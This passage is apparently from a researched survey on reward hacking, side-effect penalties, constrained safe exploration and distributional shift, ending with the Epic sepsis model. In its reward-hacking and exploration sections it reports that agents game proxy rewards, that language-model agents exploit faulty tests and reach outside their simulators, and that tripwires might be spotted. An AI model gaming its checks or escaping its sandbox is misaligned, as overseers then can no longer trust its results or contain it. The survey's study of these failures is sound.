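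Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. For M comparisons and a permitted divergence K, which corresponds to d², they showed in a simplified mathematical model that the best possible gain grows roughly as:

√(min{ln M, K})

While K is less than ln M, the gain from optimisation rises in proportion to d, as it does at the start of Gao's curve. Once K exceeds ln M, the data cannot support any further gain, and more optimisation only risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

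Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward each proxy could achieve. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), 500 times as much data would increase it by only about 40%. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels and around 95% when random noise had changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted just as well, so the slow growth is much more certain than the square root.

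These results, from much newer models, support Gao's main findings that a learned reward helps up to a point and that this point depends on the quality of the proxy. However, both studies used a gold model in place of people. Its scores are consistent and unaffected by fatigue or misleading camera angles, so the curves leave out human errors like the one with the robot hand.

### Can a proxy be unhackable?

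A better proxy moves the peak, but a designer would prefer one with no peak at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

J is a policy's expected total reward. Moving from π to π′ would look like an improvement and actually make things worse.

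One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all.

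This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, half the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. They score 0.5 and 0 on the proxy, but are worth 0.5 and 1 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in general, if an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if all policies score the same on one of the two rewards. Limiting the agent to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not help.

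For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. The condition rules out sets of two policies, since two points always lie on one line. If the true reward ranks one policy above the other, a proxy can agree, reverse the order or rank them equally, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, hackable or useless, respectively.

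The theorem covers every pair of policies, including ones that training would never reach, so a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues note that a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve climate change by chance, but the possibility of such a policy is enough to make its reward hackable. They admit that their definition is arguably too strict.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a more practical test. It requires a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does. In the invented best-of-n case, choosing from 22,000 answers is not reward hacking by this test, because the result is still 0.75 better than the original model. Choosing from 150 gives a better result, however, so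 a developer who used only this test would miss a quarter of the possible gain.

### Side effects

The owner of the three-room robot also cares about things that none of the rooms' rewards cover, such as the vase in the hall. Weld and Etzioni's planner needed a list of conditions to protect. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change in general, so that the designer would not have to foresee every kind of damage.

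A naive side-effect penalty subtracts points according to how far the world is from its starting state. An agent with this penalty resists all change, including changes that people make. For example, if someone takes a cup from the table, a robot has a reason to put it back.

A better baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, so that it is not responsible for the colleague's cup. But doing nothing can also cause harm, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The result also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan changes constantly if the description includes the position of its blades, but not at all if it includes only whether the fan is on.

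A distance penalty also fails to distinguish changes that people can reverse from those they can't. In 2018, Krakovna and other DeepMind researchers proposed a penalty called relative reachability. In its simplest form, it is the share of situations that the agent could still have reached if it had waited but can't reach after acting. A fuller version also counts situations that now take longer to reach.

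Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. The agent receives several test goals, which can be random, and estimates how well it could achieve each one. If Qᵢ(a) is the best expected result on test goal i after action a, the penalty is:

|Q₁(a) − Q₁(wait)| + |Q₂(a) − Q₂(wait)| + …

DeepMind's gridworld with the box, where only the push into the corner is irreversible, shows how the three penalties differ. The table starts from the visible points for each route. The penalties are invented and apply only to the step in which the agent pushes the box:

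| Penalty | Corner | Sideways | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 43 | Pushes it into the corner |
| Distance: 10 points per square that the box moves | 45 − 10 = 35 | 43 − 10 = 33 | Pushes it into the corner |
| Relative reachability: 10 × share of situations lost | 45 − 10 × 0.6 = 39 | 43 − 0 = 43 | Pushes it sideways |
| Attainable utility: 0.5 × total change | 45 − 0.5 × 12 = 39 | 43 − 0.5 × 3 = 41.5 | Pushes it sideways |

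The last row assumes two test goals. The first is to have the box on its original square, for which the agent could earn 10 points if it waited, 0 after the corner push and 8 after the sideways push. The second is to have the box in the corner, for which it could earn 8 points if it waited, 10 after the corner push and 7 after the sideways push. Compared with waiting, the corner push changes the points available for the two goals by 10 and 2, and the sideways push changes them by 2 and 1.

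Attainable utility preservation counts gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to achieve test goals. It therefore discourages the agent from gaining power, which was Omohundro's concern. For example, it penalises disabling an off switch, because this makes the agent better able to achieve almost any test goal. Relative reachability may not penalise this, because disabling the switch need not put any situation out of the agent's reach.

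In 2020, Turner and colleagues tried the method in SafeLife, a larger game with moving patterns that an agent can easily disrupt. Using a single random test goal prevented many side effects and only modestly reduced performance. This is encouraging, but in a game the agent is still given the possible states and can practise safely. Both methods also need a weight for the penalty. If it is too low, the agent breaks things, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. Neither method can distinguish an unwanted permanent change, such as a broken vase, from a wanted one, such as an egg cracked for an omelette, so someone still has to decide which changes are welcome.

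### Remedies for reward hacking

Most of the remedies that Amodei and colleagues proposed address only some causes of reward hacking. An upper limit on the reward removes the incentive to find a bug that gives a million points, but it doesn't stop a robot from switching off its camera to get the normal reward. Training a reward model in advance and then freezing it prevents the agent from influencing it, but the Pong agents exploited a reward model of this kind. Continuing to update the model avoids the Pong problem but gives the agent a chance to influence the people who supply the feedback.

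Combining several rewards works better if their errors differ. Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward predictors. Later studies that Aouad and colleagues cite found that combining reward models reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it. One reason is that models with similar training can overrate the same answers.

Many developers also penalise divergence from the original model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the true reward at a given divergence. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty helps only developers who already know roughly where the true reward peaks, and finding that peak requires some measure of the true reward.

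A tripwire is a deliberate weakness that an agent could exploit but should not. If the agent exploits it, the system raises an alarm and shuts the agent down. Tripwires can reveal a problem but do not fix it, and a very capable agent might recognise them. Pan and colleagues instead tried to detect hacking by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, although some reached almost 90% on others.

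Human feedback is the most useful of these remedies because people can object to behaviour that nobody predicted, but it works only while they can judge what they see. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a faulty reward and proves, under its assumptions, that the resulting policy does no worse than a reference policy. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then testing that policy separately before deployment, which is sound advice even if their theorem exaggerates the danger.

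### Were these only designers' mistakes?

Amodei and colleagues argued that errors in choosing an objective have general causes, such as goals that nobody can fully observe, which make the right objective hard for any designer to choose. They were answering in advance the objection that each failure is one person's error. The examples do look that way in hindsight, since OpenAI could have rewarded laps and the block-stacking researchers could have checked which way up the block was.

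The work on learned rewards supports them. In Gao's experiments, nobody wrote a bad formula and every label agreed with the gold model, but the proxy still failed under enough optimisation. Other evidence supports the objection. Pan and colleagues wrote their faulty rewards deliberately, and four of the nine did no harm. Skalse and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care.

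Most of these agents ran in games and simulators, where the worst outcome was a lost race or a stuck car. But the same fault had already affected a deployed system. Pan and colleagues cite research on YouTube, which gave too much weight to watch time and made its users less satisfied. Language-model agents have since exploited faulty tests in programming tasks, where the reward often depends on whether the tests pass.

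## 2015 to 2026: safe exploration, or learning by trial without causing damage

An agent with a correctly specified reward can still do damage while it learns how to earn it. Reinforcement learning requires exploration, which means trying actions with unknown results, some of which are permanent. One common method, epsilon-greedy, makes the agent choose a random action some of the time. Another, R-max, makes it treat every untried action as promising. Amodei and colleagues point out that neither method has any means of avoiding danger. Exploring this way loses a few points in an Atari game, but it may crash a robot helicopter.

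Engineers often deal with this by adding a fixed rule, such as making the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) describes a factory robot arm that might flail at random when training starts, and suggests putting a barrier around it. These precautions cover only the dangers the designers foresaw, so researchers have looked for more general methods.

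### A limit on expected harm

Much of this research uses a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary decision process consists of situations, actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost, which measures harm separately from the reward, and a limit, d. If J_r(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is:

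maximize J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Suppose a delivery robot can follow two policies. Over a hundred runs, the fast policy earns 10 points and causes 5 collisions, while the slow one earns 6 points and causes 1. The owner will accept at most 2 collisions per hundred runs. If the robot uses the fast policy for a share p of its runs, it causes 5p + (1 − p) collisions, which reaches 2 when p is a quarter. This mixture earns 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 points, the most the robot can earn within the limit.

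The owner could instead subtract λ points from the robot's score for each collision. The fast policy is then worth 10 − 5λ and the slow one 6 − λ, which are equal when λ is 1. With a lower penalty the robot always drives fast, and with a higher one it always drives slowly. When the penalty is exactly 1, the best mixture of the two policies scores the same as any other, so no fixed penalty reliably produces the result the owner wants.

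Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements. A designer usually knows how many collisions are acceptable but cannot calculate the right penalty before training. Critics reply that somebody still has to define the cost being constrained, and a designer who forgets to penalize breaking a vase in the reward can forget it in the cost too. Ray and colleagues accept this, but argue that people can teach a system a cost function by giving feedback, as they can with a reward. They also expect a rule against hitting people to carry over between tasks more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product.

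A limit on the average can also allow rare disasters. A robot with 25 unsafe steps in every run has the same average as one with 500 in one run out of 20 and none in the others. To guard against such disasters, a designer can limit the probability of a very bad run, or the average number of unsafe steps in the worst 5% of runs, which is 25 for the first robot and 500 for the second.

### Adjusting the price

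The Lagrangian method changes the price during training. It solves:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

In practice, the program raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Suppose the delivery robot's λ starts at 0. After each round of a hundred runs, λ rises by 0.1 for each collision above the limit or falls by 0.1 for each collision below it. In each round, the robot uses whichever policy is better at the current λ, and drives slowly if they are equal. It drives fast for four rounds, which raises λ to 1.2, then slowly for three, which lowers it to 0.9. After that, it drives fast in one round out of four.

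This is the best mixture, and it averages exactly 2 collisions per round. But the first four rounds caused 20 collisions when the limit allowed 8, and each later fast round also exceeds it. The method therefore suits only owners who can tolerate such violations while the penalty adjusts.

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) in 2017 to keep the cost within the limit throughout training. At each update, CPO estimates how small changes to the current policy would affect reward and cost, then picks the change with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit. Its success depends on how accurate those estimates are.

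### Blocking dangerous actions

Like Arkin's ethical governor, a shield checks each proposed action rather than the average harm a policy causes. It uses a model of the machine and its surroundings to identify unsafe actions and replaces them with safe ones.

One kind of shield uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. A simple version of the rule is:

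h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. If h is the distance to a wall and α is 0.1, a robot 2 metres from the wall may move at most 20 centimetres closer in the next step, and a robot 1 metre away may move at most 10 centimetres closer. The robot can keep approaching the wall but never reaches it. If the policy outputs a larger move, the shield replaces it with the closest permitted one.

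*Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) reports substantially fewer violations when a filter of this kind controlled a robot arm and a humanoid, with no measurable loss in normal performance. As with Weld and Etzioni's planner, the guarantee fails if the model is wrong. For example, a robot on a wet floor may slide into the wall after an action that passed the check.

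A person can also block an agent's dangerous actions. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues in 2017, a person did this while an agent learned Atari games, and a second program learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. Someone has to recognise each danger in time, which is difficult with a fast machine. A robot that chooses 60 actions a second makes 216,000 decisions an hour. The agent could instead ask for help, but Amodei and colleagues note that it would have to judge which actions are risky and would need something safe to do while it waits.

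Demonstrations reduce the need to explore, because an expert shows the agent how to do the task and the agent then tries only small variations. This requires an expert, and the demonstrations may not include the situations where the agent later gets into trouble. Simulation moves the dangerous trials into a program where a crash does no harm, but the simulator must resemble the real world closely enough for what the agent learns to apply there. The simulator must also be isolated from outside systems, which some language-model agents have reached during training runs.

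### Safety Gym

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 so that researchers could compare such methods on the same tasks. A simulated robot has to reach a series of places, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. It may be a simple point-shaped robot, a car or a four-legged robot called Doggo. Depending on the task, the robot must keep out of marked areas and avoid hitting fragile vases, pillars and moving objects or pressing the wrong buttons. The layout changes at random before each run, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route.

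There are 18 tasks with hazards, plus nine without hazards for checking whether an algorithm can do the job at all. Each step with an unsafe contact adds one point, whatever the robot touched, so driving through a marked area counts as much as hitting a moving object. Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average of 25 points per run of 1,000 steps. They also recorded the cost rate, the total points from training divided by the number of steps.

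They tested two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, which ignore the cost, a version of each with an adjustable penalty, and CPO. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, relative to ordinary PPO:

| Algorithm | Reward at the end | Cost above the limit at the end | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
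| PPO with adjustable penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with adjustable penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The two versions with adjustable penalties roughly met the limit. CPO failed to meet it on almost every task, apparently because its estimates were inaccurate. This finding contradicted the 2017 results and is more convincing because Joshua Achiam, who led the work on CPO, co-wrote the benchmark. The comparison was imperfect because the researchers tuned each algorithm by hand and left out a failure-predicting component used in the original CPO experiments.

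In these tests, the algorithms that met the safety limit lost two-thirds or more of the reward. On the Doggo tasks, PPO with an adjustable penalty earned almost no reward, although ordinary PPO had learned to walk and do the tasks.

### Harm during training

An algorithm can meet the limit by the end of training and still do a great deal of damage during it. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 runs. Even a robot that kept exactly to the limit of 25 per run from the start would have spent 250,000 steps in unsafe contact. This does not matter in a simulator, but a real robot might break its surroundings, or itself, long before it finished learning.

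The cost rate measures this damage better than the final cost does, but it is an average, so a long, careful period at the end can make a dangerous start look acceptable. Costs that swing widely can also give the same rate as steady ones.

Ray and colleagues explain that standard algorithms have trouble reducing harm during training because they learn directly from recent experience and then discard it, so they need repeated accidents to retain what they have learned about the causes. They recommend methods that store past experience or learn a model of the world, which an agent can use to predict a collision without crashing.

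A model alone does not make the first action safe. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some prior knowledge of how the machine behaves. Newer methods therefore start with a cautious policy, or with data from earlier use, and improve from there.

### Learning on a real car

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a small remote-controlled race car at ETH Zurich. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. It started with a cautious policy from a simulator and kept learning on the real track.

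Before each action, the program makes a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the car takes the action and then returns to the cautious policy. It adds this estimate to the cost so far in the run, and if the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. For example, if the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4, the car can take an action with an estimated future cost of 5 but not one with an estimate of 7. The estimate is higher where the program has less data about how the car behaves, so the car explores cautiously at first and more freely as it collects more.

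The new policy practises inside a learned model of the car. If it triggers the takeover there, the run ends and it receives only the cautious policy's expected reward. This favours routes that are faster but still safe enough to avoid a takeover. After training on the real track, the car earned about twice as much reward as the cautious policy. Wendl and colleagues report that, averaged over five training runs, it stayed within the cost limit throughout.

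Vignola and colleagues used a similar car but began with recordings of real drives. Their program learns several models of the car and accepts a policy only if the predicted penalty is within a set limit in every model. If five models predict penalties of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9 and the limit is 5, the program rejects the policy because 9 exceeds the limit, even though the average is 3. On the real car, this method stayed within the limit in three training runs, while a version that checked only the average had higher penalties during training.

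These are good results for learning on a physical machine, but "safe" has a narrow meaning here. In the second study, the cost was the energy the car lost in collisions, so a gentle bump counted for little. Both methods limit the expected total cost, so they still allow some collisions. The mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised version of the problem, which assumes, among other things, that random disturbances follow a bell curve and that the program's uncertainty estimates are reliable. On the cars, both teams used groups of neural networks and treated disagreement between them as uncertainty, but the networks may all agree and still be wrong about a situation that none has encountered.

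### Guarantees outside the simulator

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues at Caltech tried to guarantee safety during training while still using PPO. Each update follows the direction that improves the reward as closely as possible while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability later policies can exceed the limit only by a small amount that depends on errors in the estimates.

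The difficulty is the amount of data needed to make those errors small. For a policy with n adjustable numbers, the number of practice runs before each update must be at least:

2nB² × ln(4n/δ) / ε²

B is the largest value any part of the estimated gradient can take, ε is the permitted sampling error, and δ is the chance that the bound fails at one update. With 100,000 adjustable numbers, B = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the formula requires about 400 million runs per update. After 100 updates, the guarantee would still hold with probability at least 90%.

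Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet this requirement or the condition on the size of each update. They also lacked tight limits on the systematic errors that PPO introduces. The proof therefore does not cover the policies they put on real robots, although the method still worked well. In simulation, a humanoid learned to squat without dropping below a height limit, and did so more safely than with CPO or an adjustable penalty. Ordinary PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well, but only with the right penalty, which the researchers could not know in advance.

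The trained policies then ran on a real humanoid and a small drone without further training, and the drone avoided moving obstacles. To prepare the policies for this, the team had varied friction, sensor errors and other conditions in the simulator. These trials show that the behaviour can transfer to real machines, but the violation rates used to compare the method with others come from simulation.

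### How much deployed systems explore

In 2019, Ray and colleagues expected developers to move towards training directly in the real world, because simulators would not capture human behaviour and other complex systems well enough. In 2026, Vignola and colleagues still described reinforcement learning as largely confined to settings with an accurate simulator or good demonstrations. They trained a car on a real track, but their method uses separate runs and in effect needs a person to reset the car between them. A delivery robot in a street or a controller in a power station cannot return to its starting state after every mistake.

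Online services can experiment with less harm from each mistake. Ray and colleagues cite the use of reinforcement learning to choose content for social media users, where a poor choice usually wastes a moment of someone's time. But they also mention extremist recommendations. The harm from these may build up over many choices, so a measure of harm that scores each choice separately could miss it.

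The safest method in current use for robots is to train them only in a simulator, as the Caltech team did. The humanoid and the drone could not hurt anyone by experimenting, but they also could not learn from situations the simulator left out.

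## 2016 to 2026: distributional shift, when use differs from training

Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use, as with the cleaning robot on the factory floor. It can also affect a program that never explores and only answers questions.

### Three ways the data can change

Let x be an input, such as a patient's records, and y the correct answer, such as whether the patient develops sepsis, in which a severe reaction to infection damages the organs. Then p(x) is how common each input is, p(y) is how common each answer is, and p(y|x) is how likely each answer is for a given input.

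| What changes | What stays the same | Example for a program that predicts sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, p(x) | The relation, p(y\|x) | The hospital admits more elderly patients |
| How common each outcome is, p(y) | What cases of each outcome look like, p(x\|y) | An outbreak makes sepsis more common |
| The relation, p(y\|x) | Possibly the inputs | A new strain of bacteria makes sepsis more likely after the same early signs |

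The share of a program's alarms that are correct depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose a program detects 80% of sepsis cases and also raises an alarm for 10% of other patients. If 100 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it raises 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 47% are correct. If only 20 develop sepsis, the same program raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so 14% are correct. Engineers can adjust its probabilities if they know the new rate. A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is harder to notice, because the inputs may look the same as before and engineers can detect the change only from new cases with known outcomes.

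### Confident, silent errors

A system that reports its uncertainty gives people a chance to check its answer. If a medical system gives a wrong answer with 99% confidence, a doctor may never review the case.

Many classifiers cannot answer "none of these". They give each category they know a score and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Suppose a program that knows only cats and dogs sees a fox, and gives "dog" a score of 6 and "cat" a score of 1. Its probability for "dog" is:

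e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹) ≈ 0.993

The fox looks more like a dog than a cat, and the formula turns that comparison into near-certainty that it is a dog.

Arnold and Toner describe a fictional chemical plant where software trained on millions of hours of data determines when it is safe to open the exhaust vents. It works so well that the staff come to trust it. When a windstorm disrupts several sensors, the software still reports "safe", the operators leave the vents open, and a cloud of chlorine drifts towards the city. A driverless car could fail in the same way on an unfamiliar kind of road, as could a targeting program that encounters an unfamiliar vehicle.

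### Predicting the error rate in use

Suppose a detector errs on 2% of day images and 20% of night images. If 90% of the training data are day images, and the engineers test the detector on images in the same proportions, they measure an error rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If half the images in use are taken at night, the error rate in use is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

Engineers can use importance weighting to predict the higher error rate before anybody labels an image from the new setting. Each test image receives the weight p\*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀ is its frequency in the training data and p\* its frequency in use. A day image counts 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times and a night image 0.5/0.1 = 5 times. On 1,000 test images, the detector makes 18 errors on day images and 20 on night images. The weighted total is 18 × 0.56 + 20 × 5 ≈ 110, or 11% of 1,000. Engineers can also retrain the detector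 with these weights, so that each night image counts nine times as much as a day image.

The estimate becomes unreliable when a condition is rare in training. If only one of the 1,000 images shows night, its weight is 500. The estimated error rate is then about 51% if the detector gets that image wrong and 1% if it gets it right. If the training data contain no night images, reweighting is impossible because calculating the weight would require division by zero.

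The method also assumes that p(y|x) has not changed, which nobody can check from unlabelled images. Some methods replace this assumption with one about how errors arise. Suppose three programs answer the same yes-or-no question and make their errors independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are a and b, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Three pairs of programs give three equations for three unknown accuracies, which can be solved without knowing any of the correct answers. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of cases, and each program does better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%. But programs that learned from the same data often make the same mistakes, and the calculation then counts shared errors as evidence of accuracy.

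### Benchmarks of damaged and unfamiliar data

Engineers can also create difficult conditions deliberately. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which consists of damaged copies of the test photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The copies have 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Networks must not be trained on these corruptions, because the benchmark tests how they handle conditions they have not seen.

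Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet, an older one. For one kind of corruption, the score is:

corruption error = (network's errors over five severities) / (AlexNet's errors over five severities)

The final score is the average over all 15 kinds of damage. ResNet-50, a newer network, made errors on 23.9% of undamaged images, 45% fewer than AlexNet's 43.5%. On damaged images, its score was only 23.3% lower than AlexNet's.

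A separate measure compares how much each network's error rate rises from undamaged to damaged images. If AlexNet's error rate rose from 40% to 80% in fog and a newer network's rose from 20% to 60%, the newer network would make fewer errors but lose just as much accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in this measure from AlexNet to the ResNet networks, although classifiers had become more accurate over those several years.

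They also tested whether a network's answer stays the same when an image changes slightly, for example by sliding one pixel at a time. The test doesn't measure whether the answers are correct, so a program that always answered "dog" would score perfectly.

Both tests measure average performance under conditions that nobody designed to make the network fail. Corruption benchmarks are therefore about accidents, while work on adversarial examples is closer to the study of misuse, because researchers look for the worst small change an attacker could make.

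A fixed list of corruptions still covers only what its designers thought of. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare networks for others. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) therefore presents a benchmark built from shifts that occur in real use. In one test, a program learns to find tumours in tissue images from some hospitals, then has to find them in images from another. The test includes whatever differs between the hospitals, even if nobody anticipated it.

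### Recognising uncertainty

A detector of unfamiliar inputs might flag an input when the classifier's highest probability is low, when several networks disagree, or when the input is far from all the training examples. The first test would miss the fox, which the classifier called a dog with 99.3% confidence. Familiar-looking inputs can also mislead a system. In another of Arnold and Toner's stories, driverless taxis learn to brake when they recognise a face close to the windscreen, which engineers test by standing in front of the cars. The taxis later brake for a singer's face on bus advertisements and cause thousands of collisions. A detector of unfamiliar faces might have missed the problem, because the advertisement does show a face, but in a new context.

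Calibration makes a program's stated confidence match how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. A common correction divides all the scores by one number, chosen using labelled examples. Dividing the fox's scores by 2.5 would lower the probability of "dog" from 99% to 88%. But a program calibrated on old data may not stay calibrated in use. If the day-and-night detector reports 96% confidence for every image, it is well calibrated on its training mixture. In use it is right only 89% of the time, and at night only 80%.

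Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one. For the set to include the right answer at least 90% of the time, an engineer takes, say, 99 labelled cases that the program did not train on. The engineer scores each case as one minus the probability that the program gave to the correct answer, and takes the 90th smallest score as the limit. If the limit is 0.7, the program lists every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. For a patient with probabilities of 50% for pneumonia, 35% for bronchitis and 15% for neither, it lists both diseases.

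This guarantee holds even for a poor model, which just produces longer lists, but only if new cases come from the same source as the 99 labelled ones. It also holds only on average. Lists that include the right answer for 92% of day images and 72% of night images meet the 90% target when nine in ten images are taken by day. If half are taken at night, the lists include the right answer only 82% of the time. Importance weights can correct this, but they fail under the same conditions as before.

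A program that recognises it is uncertain can take a cautious action or ask a person. But a person with little time or information may not help, as the Patriot crew's mistake in Kuwait showed. Asking also takes up people's attention. A program that reads 10,000 scans a day and refers 5% of them creates 500 extra reviews a day, and if most of those scans are ordinary, doctors may stop looking carefully.

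### Training on more varied data

Developers train programs on data from several sources to try to prevent this problem. A program that works at several hospitals probably relies less on the habits of any one of them. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that diverse patient populations helped predictions of delirium, sepsis and kidney injury carry over between hospitals, although the research team was assessing its own earlier work.

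Training data from varied sources may still become out of date if it all comes from one period. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on records from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 intensive-care patients from 2017 to 2019, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in its original period. A more elaborate method added 1,500 recent records without outcomes to labelled data from 2008 to 2016, but it missed about as many cases as ordinary training on the labelled data alone.

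### The Epic sepsis model

One of the best-documented failures in use involved a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model. Every 15 minutes, it calculates a score from 0 to 100 based on a patient's records. Epic had developed it on 405,000 patient encounters at three health organisations, which did not include the University of Michigan's hospital system.

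In 2021, Michigan researchers published a test on 27,697 of their own patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The researchers identified sepsis from official surveillance criteria and from diagnostic codes combined with signs of inflammation and organ failure.

The Michigan team used the area under the curve, or AUROC, to measure how well Epic's model separated patients with sepsis from those without it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63.

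With an alarm at scores of 6 or more, the results were:

| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Stays with an alarm | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Sepsis cases that the model missed | 1,709 (67% of sepsis cases) |
| Sepsis cases that the model identified | 843 (33%) |
| Identified cases without timely antibiotics | 183 (7%) |

About one alarm in eight was correct. The most useful alarms were for the 183 patients whom doctors had not treated in time, about one in every 38 hospital stays with an alarm.

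Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the setup hypothetical and said that hospitals must tune the model before using it. It also said that the threshold was low and would suit a team that wanted to check many patients, and that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might have missed. The last point is fair, because even an alarm that is often false can save lives. The complaint about the threshold is weaker. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more than the two-thirds of cases the model already missed, and AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and the hospital used it for its own alerts.

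### How much of the failure was distributional shift?

The difference between 0.63 and Epic's figures came partly from how Epic labelled sepsis, as well as from a change of patients. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated its onset by when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which is a poor proxy for sepsis they have not yet noticed. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but used a different definition.

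Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how a sepsis model's accuracy depended on the timing of its scores in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they used only scores from before doctors ordered tests or treatment. The model used treatments such as antibiotics as clues, so much of its apparent foresight depended on doctors having already acted. Some of the decline may also be because the model had few records that early.

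Other studies show more clearly how differences between hospitals' patients affected the model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an analysis of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

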